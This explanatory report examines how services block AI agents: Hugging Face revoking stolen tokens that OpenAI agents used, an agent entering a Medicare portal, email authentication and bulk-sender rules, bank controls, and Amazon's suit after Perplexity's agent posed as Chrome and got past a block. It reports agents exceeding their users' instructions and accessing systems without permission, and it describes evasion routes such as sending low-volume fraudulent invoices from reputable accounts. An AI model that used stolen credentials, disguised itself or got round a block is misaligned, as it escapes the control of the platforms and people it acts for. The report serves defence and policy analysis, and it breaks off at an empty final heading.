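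Wijk and colleagues also describe how some agents reacted to losing access. One received an error message, assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the other agents that a Hugging Face token no longer worked. A vague error may therefore delay an agent longer than a clear refusal, though it would also confuse legitimate users whose tokens the platform had cancelled.

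Hugging Face took all of these measures before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI. It didn't know whether the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model, and none of the measures required knowing.

OpenAI's information was still useful. Willison writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they were already revoked. But OpenAI's own account mentions only two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, so others may still have worked. A platform that has locked an agent out should therefore still ask the developer, if there is one, for its records.

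Some of these credentials should have stopped working before July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run commands, and it recommends credentials that expire quickly and have few permissions. An expired token is useless to a thief even if the theft goes unnoticed. Hugging Face could also search its public pages for tokens and cancel any it finds, which might have caught the 14 in the public dataset.

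TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier breach, after which Hugging Face revoked exposed tokens and notified the people affected. It also advised all other users to replace their tokens and consider ones with narrower permissions. Users have to update every program that relied on an old token, but this is much less disruptive than a break-in.

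### The Medicare portal and the open-source maintainer

Hugging Face noticed its intruders, though slowly. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal did not stop it. The government received a report about it 84 days later, on 10 September.

The portal had the same kinds of controls as any other service with accounts, but its operator needed a reason to use them. The operator would have had to notice that a visitor was somewhere it shouldn't be, or was doing something a real user would not do. By September, ending the agent's access could prevent another visit but couldn't undo the first one. This is especially serious for a health service because it can't take back a medical record that an intruder has read, while a bank can sometimes recover a payment.

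Since patients need the portal to make claims, its operator would do better to set a lower threshold for blocking only for the most sensitive actions, such as opening many people's records in a short time. The operator could also test its alarms with its own agent.

The open-source maintainer who rejected the Mythos agent's code in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests had a much easier job than Hugging Face did. Strangers can usually propose changes to an open-source project, but a change has no effect until a maintainer accepts it, so the code stays out even if the maintainer never notices it. On Hugging Face, a valid token worked until somebody cancelled it, so the agents benefited from every hour the theft went unnoticed.

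Platforms could copy this for their riskiest actions, for example by holding a request to download a whole private dataset until the owner confirms it. However, the owner needs enough information to judge the request. A few of OpenAI's agents got access to restricted Hugging Face datasets just by asking. A maintainer can read and test proposed code before approving it, but a request for access probably contains little more than a name and a reason.

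Approval also takes time, and many open-source maintainers are unpaid. An agent can write a hundred proposals in the time a volunteer takes to read one properly. If the volunteer starts approving them without reading, approval no longer protects the project. Rejecting one piece of code also leaves the agent's account open, so the agent can offer the same code to another project.

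## How email providers refuse an agent's mail and mailboxes

Email providers can refuse an agent in two ways. The provider that hosts the agent's mailbox can close it, and many of the agent's other accounts depend on that mailbox. The providers of the people the agent writes to can also reject its mail without the host's help or permission. This matters if the host ignores complaints, or if there is no host because the agent runs its own mail server on a rented machine.

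Neither kind of refusal necessarily stops an agent from using email. If Gmail rejects an agent's mail, the agent can still write to people who use Yahoo. If the host closes the mailbox, the agent can no longer use that address at all, but its operator may open another mailbox elsewhere.

### From the agent's server to the inbox

Suppose the agent on the rented server runs its own mail server and sends a fraudulent invoice to somebody with a Gmail account. Google's *Email sender guidelines* and Yahoo's *FAQs* describe most of the checks the message would face. Providers run these checks in different orders and usually weigh several results together.

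1. The agent's server connects to Gmail's, which sees its internet address. Gmail looks up the name registered for that address and checks that the name leads back to the same address.
2. Gmail checks SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a public list of the internet addresses that may send mail for a domain.
3. It checks DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a signature on the message that receivers verify with a public key published by the domain's owner.
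4. It applies DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), under which the domain in the visible "From" line must match one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to reject mail that fails, put it in the spam folder or do nothing special.
5. It considers the reputation of the address and the domain, which falls when recipients report their mail as spam. Yahoo also considers the reputation of the links in a message and of the network it came from.
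6. It may consult shared blocklists, databases of internet addresses with a record of abuse.
7. A content filter, trained on very large numbers of messages, judges the message itself.
8. Gmail delivers the invoice to the inbox or the spam folder, returns a temporary error so that the agent's server has to try again later, or rejects it permanently.

SPF, DKIM and DMARC show which domain a message came from, but a fraudster can set up all three for a newly bought domain. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing emails passed DMARC in January 2020, while less than half of clean emails did. The checks are more useful for stopping an agent from forging somebody else's domain, and for giving receivers a stable name to attach a reputation to. Even this depends on domain owners setting them up properly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF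 records at only 56.5% of 12 million domains, and some of those records authorise so many addresses that they make forgery easier.

Shared blocklists are the closest thing in email to Cloudflare's network-wide blocking. Volunteers at organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop maintained the early lists, and any mail operator could subscribe. One new entry could lead many providers to refuse the same server at their next lookup. But Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) write in *Agentic AI* that some lists included entire ranges of addresses, which blocked whole regions or providers along with the abusers. An agent on a rented server could likewise get mail from the hosting company's other customers blocked.

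Large providers now rely heavily on classifiers trained on their own users' mail. According to Gamba and colleagues, this has greatly reduced spam in inboxes, but senders get no explanation from the classifiers when a message fails to arrive. Senders could dispute blocklist entries in public but have no comparable way to contest a classifier's decision. A small business that a filter mistakes for a fraudulent agent may struggle to find out what to fix.

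### The bulk-sender rules of 2024 and 2025

So many people use Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook that these providers can change the terms for almost everyone who sends email in bulk. Google announced new rules on 3 October 2023, and Yahoo introduced similar ones at the same time. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) defined bulk senders as those sending more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day. Microsoft announced similar rules on 2 April 2025.

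| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement began | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain sending close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts | A domain sending "a significant volume", with no published threshold | A domain sending 5,000 messages or more a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and similar addresses |
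| Required authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Limit on spam complaints | Below 0.3%, ideally below 0.1% | Below 0.3% | Not part of the rule |
| What happens to mail that fails authentication | Temporary error, rejection or spam folder | Spam folder or rejection | Rejection |

Google has applied its rules more strictly since November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Two Microsoft help pages conflict on how Microsoft currently treats mail that fails its requirements. *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes outright rejection, but in August 2026 *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still stated that such mail would go to the junk folder first.

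The rules changed what senders do. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for 2024: 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, 65% fewer unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same mail, senders still sent more than 140 billion unauthenticated messages that year. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024.

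Forgery is still possible under these rules because all three providers accept a DMARC policy of "none", which contains no instruction to stop forged mail. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) checked 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 31% had a policy of "none" and 29% had no DMARC record. An agent could therefore forge mail from 60% of them, although the receiver's other filters might catch it.

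None of these figures measures fraud, and a fraudulent agent can comply with the authentication rules. The limit on complaints is probably more useful against fraudulent agents. A domain that sends 5,000 messages a day reaches a 0.3% complaint rate after 15 complaints, and Google says that delivery suffers above 0.1%, which is five complaints. Recipients can report the mail without knowing that an agent wrote it. An operator could stay below the bulk threshold by using many domains (subdomains don't help, because Google counts them together), but each domain costs money and starts without a good reputation.

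A few large email providers set the terms for all senders, and they change those terms slowly. Google gave senders four months' notice and was still tightening enforcement two years after the announcement, while Microsoft gave about a month's notice. A provider can reject one domain's mail much faster, because it can apply that decision to the next message.

Providers can also reject mail by mistake. In March 2026 Microsoft warned on its support site for senders that a fault might be temporarily rejecting mail from some addresses. A business commenting on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) said that Outlook had blocked its mail for failing authentication, even though the mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested that the domains might not match, so the business may have been at fault.

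### Mail that looks like a person's

An agent can avoid most of these checks by sending very little mail from an account with a good reputation. For example, it could send ten fraudulent invoices a day, each written for its recipient, from a Gmail account that its operator has used for years. Google authenticates the messages, and ten a day is far below any bulk threshold. Yahoo can't block the servers that sent them without refusing mail from everyone else who uses Gmail. Yahoo can block that one account, but only after somebody notices the fraud.

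An agent that takes over another person's account can also benefit from that person being in recipients' contacts. Google says its filters are less likely to mark messages from contacts as spam. According to Gamba and colleagues, the email criminals with the most resources have already moved from bulk spam to targeted phishing and fraud through business email.

The bulk-sender rules offer companies little protection against invoice fraud. Google's rules don't cover mail sent to Google Workspace, its service for organisations. Microsoft said in 2025 that it did not yet plan to extend its rule to business mailboxes, because companies route mail in complicated ways that can break DMARC. Companies can use their own filters, but confirming new bank details by phone would probably protect them better.

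The published rules also don't depend on whether a machine wrote a message. Yahoo's list of factors in a sender's reputation includes addresses, domains, links, networks and authentication, but not authorship. The list is incomplete, so Yahoo may use other signals. Still, banning automated mail would be a bad idea, because shops send order confirmations automatically and many people use AI to help write ordinary messages.

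Kumaran says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If both figures describe the same mail, as many as 15 million unwanted messages could get through every day. Both figures come from Google, which can't count harmful messages that neither its filters nor its users recognised.

The recipient's email provider has even less evidence that a message came from an agent when the agent works inside its user's own mailbox. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* mentions email management as one use of OpenClaw. If such an agent answers its user's mail, its replies come from the same servers and carry the same signature and reputation as the user's own, so the recipient's provider can't refuse the agent without also refusing the user.

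The company hosting the mailbox can see more, and if the agent has its own access token, the company can cancel it. But an agent that uses webmail in the user's browser may look like the user even to that company.

### What closing a mailbox does to other accounts

Other services use a mailbox to check who somebody is, so closing it can affect much more than mail. Services email links to confirm new accounts, usually email a code or link to reset a password, and may also email one when someone logs in from an unfamiliar machine.

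Suppose an email provider closes an agent's mailbox while the agent is logged in at a code-hosting site. The agent's token for the site keeps working. A few days later, the operator moves the agent to a new server. The site doesn't recognise the machine and emails a login code, which the agent can't read, so the agent loses access to an account that the email provider doesn't control.

The email provider can't predict when this will happen. A session may last for months, and an account that uses a phone or an authenticator app for its codes may never fail. Closing the mailbox is therefore a poor way to stop an agent within the hour, though it works better at preventing the agent from opening new accounts and recovering old ones. An investigator who needs quick results should also contact the services where the agent is already logged in.

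Ordinary delivery failures show how much depends on these messages. TwoFive, a Japanese email company, describes a broadcasting service that opened registration in October 2025, when many people received their codes late or not at all. In January 2024, registration emails from an online system for high school applications failed to arrive, causing confusion just before the deadline. An agent with a closed mailbox would have the same difficulty, as would a person whose provider had closed their mailbox by mistake.

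A provider doesn't always need to close the whole mailbox. If the agent is sending fraudulent invoices, blocking outgoing mail stops them and lets the account's owner keep receiving verification codes. If the agent is opening many accounts, the provider has to stop it from reading incoming mail. The provider should also avoid giving a closed address to a new customer, who could use it to reset the passwords of the previous owner's accounts.

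### Suspended accounts and mailboxes for agents

There is little good evidence about how often providers close mailboxes because agents use them, and nobody seems to have published an independent count. In *What to do if Gmail bans your AI agent*, Perera claims that Gmail often suspends such accounts because it treats rapid use, unusual login patterns and other signs of automation as possible abuse. This explanation is plausible, but Perera works for AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for agents, and the article recommends moving to AgentMail.

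In the best-known suspensions, in February 2026, Google cut off many OpenClaw users from Antigravity, its AI development platform, because they had used it to get cheap access to Gemini models for their agents. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Varun Mohan of Google said the users had lost only Antigravity and could still use Gmail. But some users said Google had disabled their entire accounts. One posted his notice, which cited a policy violation but didn't mention OpenClaw. These reports don't show that Google closes mailboxes just because an agent reads or sends the mail.

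In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says that Google froze an organisation's entire cloud account, including its backups, after the organisation used OpenClaw. The freeze had lasted six days when the user wrote. This is one customer's account of a dispute, but the same thing could happen to someone who lets an agent use an account that also holds their mail, files and logins to other services.

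A separate mailbox limits that damage. AgentMail gives agent software its own mailbox, which the software operates with a key instead of through a webmail page. The company can close an agent's mailbox without locking a person out of theirs. Receivers that don't want mail from agents could refuse the service's domains, although this would block its honest customers too and wouldn't affect agents that use ordinary mailboxes.

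A mailbox service has a commercial reason to remove abusive agents quickly. Google holds email services responsible for what their clients send and tells them to remove spammers immediately. If several agents send from the same internet address, complaints about one can reduce delivery for all of them. Receivers therefore have some influence over a mailbox service that wants its mail to arrive, but very little over an operator who runs a mail server for a week and then abandons it.

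## How banks refuse an agent's logins and transfers

An agent can't get a bank account unless a person or company holds it, though it may be able to replace a lost mailbox within minutes. US banks must collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number before they open an account for an individual. An agent has no legal identity of its own, so any account it uses belongs to someone else.

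An agent that a bank has to refuse often has the account owner's permission. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios reporter who found that many customers give the agent their username and password, against the bank's terms.

### A payment through the bank's checks

Suppose the operator of the small software business gives the agent the password to the business's bank account and tells it to pay a new supplier. The table shows the steps involved, starting with opening the account.

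| Check | What the bank is testing for | What happens if the customer has let the agent in |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity at opening | A stranger with a false or stolen identity | The customer passes, usually before the agent arrives |
| Password | A stranger | The agent passes |
| Recognised device | A stranger | An agent on the customer's computer passes; one in a cloud browser looks like a new device |
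| Second factor, such as a texted code or an approval in the bank's app | A stranger | The agent passes if the customer helps or if it can read the codes |
| Monitoring of the session | A machine or a stranger | The bank may block the agent or ask the customer about it |
| New payee | Fraud or a mistake | The agent passes if the details are right and the customer confirms them when asked |
| Monitoring of the transfer | Fraud | The agent passes if the payment looks normal for this customer |
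| Hold | Fraud | The bank releases the money once the customer confirms |
| Account closure | Nothing new; the bank acts on what it has found | The customer and the agent both lose the account |

Only session monitoring checks whether a machine is using the account. The other checks are designed to detect strangers or fraud, not an agent that has the customer's cooperation. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did.

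Some second factors are harder for an agent to complete than others. An agent that manages a customer's email can read a code sent there, but an approval in an app on the customer's phone usually requires the customer. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) adds terms on trusted devices, biometric checks and app approvals. Even these checks confirm only that the customer agreed to a login, not what the agent will do afterwards.

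Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lets the bank send a small test payment to an outside account that a customer adds, and ask the customer for the amount. This shows that the customer can see the outside account, but an agent with access to both accounts can look up the amount.

Monitoring and holds are more useful against an agent that exceeds its instructions. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), the bank can review any scheduled transfer for fraud, delay it and contact the customer. If the agent has picked up a malicious instruction and is sending $20,000 to a criminal, the customer can refuse to confirm the transfer. This only works if the bank reaches the customer rather than an agent that answers the customer's messages. The review is also meant to catch fraud rather than bad judgement, and the agreement warns that the bank won't automatically screen an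 agent's transactions for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness".

### Finding the machine in the session

A bank has to detect agents before it can refuse them for being agents. It can compare a session with years of earlier sessions by the same customer, which gives it an advantage over a shop. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* describes a product from the fraud-detection company BioCatch that looks for an agent in the session, assesses whether it is malicious and messages the customer to check whether they authorised it. If they did, BioCatch tells the bank that it approves the agent.

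It is unclear how well banks detect agents. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking industry source who told Reuters that banks typically spot and block agents that use customers' passwords. But according to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026), JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said only that the bank blocks services based on shared passwords when it can. Chase's website terms also require agents to identify themselves and to answer truthfully when asked questions that test whether they are human, but this will detect only agents that comply.

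Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts by AI agents a week. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, given that Meta's Muse had recently topped the app download charts. Either very few customers send agents to Schwab, or Schwab fails to detect most of them.

An agent blocked from a bank's website can still phone the bank. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* cites an Axios report that some agents had contacted bank call centres. Blocking an agent on the website does little to stop a transfer if the agent can persuade staff to make it.

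### Stopping payments that are already on their way

Shutting an agent out doesn't necessarily stop the payments it has already scheduled. Under Wells Fargo's terms, if the account closes or the bank restricts it, the bank cancels all pending bill payments, including those the customer wanted, so the customer has to pay bills such as rent some other way.

Wells Fargo can't cancel an instant bill payment once it has been sent. These payments, of up to $50,000 each, usually reach the payee within seconds. The bank can pass on a request to return the money, but the payee can refuse. Wells Fargo limits the risk by offering instant payments only in its mobile app, and only to participating companies that have requested the money. For other transfers, it can lower a customer's limits at any time, which slows an agent down without closing the account.

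### What the banks announced in October 2026

Within weeks of Muse's launch in September 2026, several large US banks announced restrictions on agents. The table shows each bank's position on agents that log in with a customer's password.

| Bank | Policy on such logins | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses them | Read-only data through companies such as Plaid |
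| Citigroup | Refuses them | Read-only data through certain providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents and tells customers never to share a password | Rules on liability that it is still developing |
| Charles Schwab | Refuses them | Read-only connections for outside agents, in development |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun refusing them | – |
| Wells Fargo | Leaves the risk with the customer, but may block particular tools | Use at the customer's own risk |

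The banks cited security, but they also have a lot of money at stake. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. An agent could move a customer's spare cash to an account that pays 3% or more. Paying 3% to keep these deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

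JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). So the bank doesn't object to software moving customers' money if the software is its own. But the security argument doesn't depend on the bank's motives, because a password that lets an agent look for a better savings rate also lets it empty the account. Wells Fargo also has large deposits to protect but chose not to ban agents outright, which suggests that protecting deposits isn't JPMorgan's only reason for blocking them.

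There was little evidence of harm when the banks acted. Axios reported that some agents had tried to do things their users hadn't asked for, but Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result.

US supervisors had said little in public by then. The Paypers reports that bank executives had brought up the growth of agents with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment, and that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it goes wrong.

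### Who pays when the agent makes a mistake

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in October that customers who use outside agents should understand that "There's a liability transfer", as More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, reports. The bank had written this into its terms well before Muse appeared. Its agreement of 18 March 2026 already treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent misunderstands the customer or exceeds its authority. The bank can also cut the agent off without notice. According to More, a new version that took effect on 27 October bans outside services from using customers' logins at all. (The National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027.)

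Under Citigroup's terms, if a customer gives a password to an AI tool and the password then leaks, the bank may treat whatever anyone does with it as authorised by the customer, subject to applicable law.

That last condition matters because US banks can't settle the question by contract alone. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what a consumer loses to unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if the customer reports a stolen password promptly, and a bank can't make customers sign this protection away. But a transfer doesn't normally count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to whoever made it. So a bank has a fairly strong case for making the customer bear the loss when the customer's own agent makes a mistake. Its case is weaker when a thief steals the password from the agent's maker, because the customer never gave it to the thief. The Act covers consumers, so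 the software business in the example has less protection.

Congress wrote these rules with human helpers in mind, and courts may disagree about how they apply to software. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

The Act also says that once a customer tells the bank that somebody with the password no longer has permission, later transfers by that person count as unauthorised and the customer is no longer responsible for them. The National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider when they receive such a notice, and to be ready to replace passwords and reset registered devices. Otherwise an agent might keep paying bills from a device that the bank still trusts.

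### The precedent of screen scraping

Banks have had disputes over automated logins before. From around 2000, companies called data aggregators asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in as them and copied balances and transactions from the page. This practice, called screen scraping, let budgeting apps such as Mint show all of a customer's accounts in one place.

In late 2015 several large US banks, including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, blocked or slowed the aggregators, citing security and the load on their servers. Balances stopped updating in some customers' budgeting apps, and the customers, who had agreed to the access, often didn't know why. In a letter to shareholders in April 2016, Dimon warned that if an aggregator's employee used a customer's password to steal money, the customer would bear the loss. He made much the same point about agents ten years later.

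The blocks ended when the banks signed contracts with the outside companies. In January 2017, for example, JPMorgan agreed to send data to Mint's owner, Intuit, through a dedicated interface. With this kind of interface, the customer logs in on the bank's page and chooses which accounts to share, and the outside company receives an access token from the bank instead of the customer's password.

The access can have a time limit. In 2026, Chase began letting customers choose whether to share their data for six months, a year or indefinitely, according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*.

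Once the banks controlled access, they could charge for it. In 2025 JPMorgan told aggregators it wanted payment for data requests. JPMorganChase and Plaid (2025) announced an extension of their agreement that September, and in November Akoya (2025), another aggregator, announced a renewal with "an updated pricing structure". According to the Arizona Daily Star opinion column *New open banking rule can help Arizonans in remote areas*, JPMorgan reportedly reached pricing deals with 95% of major aggregators, and customers kept their apps. The column argues for fees, but the aggregators' own announcements are consistent with its account.

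Agents may well follow the same path. Customers wanted budgeting apps enough that banks had to offer some form of access, and JPMorgan has said that it is working on secure connections for agents. But agents may be harder for banks to handle than aggregators were. Aggregators mostly read data, so a fault would show a customer the wrong balance, whereas a faulty agent could transfer the customer's money to a stranger. Banks also had only a few large aggregators to negotiate with, while anybody can run an agent on an open-weight model, and JPMorgan won't negotiate with each person who does.

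Grasshopper Bank lets customers connect AI agents of their choice to their account data. It warns them that the technology is "largely untested" in commercial banking and that the access token is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it.

### Where a bank may not refuse

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, limits when a bank can refuse outside companies. Customers can use licensed or registered companies to read their account data, and licensed ones to start payments from their accounts. The bank must give these companies access even if it has no contract with them. It can refuse one only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its supervisor.

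The EU's right of access to bank accounts doesn't cover an unlicensed agent that logs in with its user's password, so the bank can refuse the agent under its ordinary terms and security rules. The agent could legitimately send its payment through a licensed company instead, but the customer would normally still have to approve the payment with two factors, and the company could also stop serving the agent.

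PSD2's successor keeps this arrangement. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the new rules in November 2025. The rules are meant to stop banks from obstructing licensed companies and to give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw each permission. PSD2 still applies until the new rules take effect.

The United States has a similar rule on paper. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic data about their accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that required banks to share this data for free with third parties that customers authorise. The maker of an agent could have qualified without a licence by getting the customer's authorisation and accepting duties on security and data use.

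The rule has not been repealed, but a federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing it. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026) reports that an appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review, and Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026) says its text was not yet public. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) says the proposal will probably lift the ban on data-access fees. The CFPB is also reconsidering who counts as a consumer's representative, which could decide whether the makers of agents qualify.

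Even the 2024 rule wouldn't have let an agent move money by logging in. It covered data, including the account details a third party needs to start a payment elsewhere, but other rules governed the payment itself. For now, each bank in the United States decides what to allow an agent to do.

### How much a bank can stop

A bank can do more than a website or email provider to keep an agent from coming back. If the bank closes the software business's account, the agent can't open another under an invented name, as it might with a mailbox. The operator has to apply again with real documents, and the bank may ask why the last account closed. Other banks make the same identity checks, so an agent has few ways to send or receive ordinary bank transfers without passing those checks. An agent that defrauds people also needs an account to receive their money, and the bank that holds the account can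 freeze any money that has arrived.

Banks can also hold a large payment to a new payee for a day. The delay is only a minor inconvenience for most customers, and it gives them a chance to notice a mistake or fraud.

The identity checks are much weaker when a real person is willing to hold the account for the agent, because they establish who holds the account but not who operates it. An agent starts with the bank's trust if its operator has an old account and a good record, and people sometimes lend their identity to others. A customer whose bank refuses agents can also move to one that accepts them. This is fine if the agent is harmless, but it means a ban at the six firms in the table won't keep agents out of banking.

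Holds may also be hard to manage if many agents go wrong at once. If a popular agent malfunctioned in 100,000 accounts at one bank on the same day, and staff needed five minutes on the phone to confirm a held payment in each, the calls would take more than 8,000 hours. The bank could send automated messages instead, but some of the agents might answer them.

TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are preparing to shut customers' accounts quickly and restore them afterwards. This would stop the agents, but it would also stop customers from receiving wages, paying rent and buying food. A bank that can identify the affected accounts should try narrower measures first. It could cancel the agent's token or reset the password and the registered devices, then hold payments to new payees while letting the customer's regular bills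 go through. Closing the account makes sense if the customer is part of the fraud, but the bank should restore it if the customer only trusted the wrong agent.

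## Whether a service may lawfully refuse an AI agent, and who can order it to

Shops, email providers and most banks can usually refuse an AI agent without permission. Getting a court to keep the agent out is much harder, as Amazon found when it sued Perplexity. If a service admits a dangerous agent, governments could try to use some emergency powers to make it refuse, but lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes.

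### Blocking an agent by technical means

A private business in the United States can generally choose whom it deals with, and software has no right of its own to use a website. Amazon shut out Meta's Muse only weeks after losing an important ruling against Perplexity, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). That ruling concerned the use of anti-hacking law against Perplexity and did not oblige Amazon to admit any agent.

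Exceptions include EU banks, which must admit licensed payment companies, and websites that US courts have occasionally ordered to stop blocking somebody. In 2017 a federal court ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, a company that analysed public LinkedIn profiles for employers, while their lawsuit continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that order twice. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court eventually found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban on its conduct.

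A dominant platform that admits its own agent but blocks rivals' agents may also face competition claims. A disabled customer who can't use a shop's website without an agent might claim discrimination. These arguments seem largely untested for agents, so a service that wants to block an agent has little reason to wait.

### How Amazon tried to keep Perplexity out

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon's lawyer set out the history of the dispute in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Comet's agent was logging in to customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon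 blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block.

Amazon sent the letter on 31 October 2025 and sued four days later. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US anti-hacking law, which carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Amazon made a similar claim under California's computer-access law.

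On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. According to the legal-technology company HaystackID, the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order just before it was due to take effect. On 4 August three appeal judges unanimously cancelled it, so Perplexity never had to comply.

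### Why the court held that the user was accessing Amazon

Suppose a customer asks Comet to find a hard drive on Amazon.

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out what to do next and send the Assistant an instruction, such as to click a button.
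4. The Assistant clicks, and the customer's browser sends the next request to Amazon.

The judges found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers directly, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They also rejected the idea that Perplexity accessed them by using the Assistant, because they thought the customer was using it. The Assistant itself could not be breaking the law either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer unlawfully, which means a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

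The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise customers who merely sent an agent to their own accounts. It rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one.

Ten years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result in a similar-looking dispute. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social-network accounts together. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, but Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. Power Ventures switched addresses and continued to access them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users still consent to it, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.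 Judge Chesney had applied the same principle to Perplexity's agents.

The appeal judges in 2026 distinguished the two cases by first asking who was accessing Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray, the 2016 court had assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook and concentrated on whether the company had permission. The 2026 judges decided that the customer was accessing Amazon, so they did not need to consider whether Perplexity had permission.

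This makes the law depend heavily on where the software runs. That matters much less to Amazon than to the court, because either way, software that Amazon has told to stay out is placing orders. Agents that run on their provider's computers, as Muse does, look more like Power Ventures, because the provider's own machines contact the shop. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid this. If they do so by moving agents onto customers' computers, shops will find the agents harder to recognise, as with OpenAI's personal agents.

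The August reasoning would probably not protect the operator of the agent on the rented server, because the operator is a person whose server contacts the shop directly. The shop would still have to prove that the operator lacked permission. That would be difficult for pages anyone can see, because the Ninth Circuit held in the hiQ case that copying public data is not access without authorisation. It would be easier for an account that the shop had already closed.

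### What the decision left open

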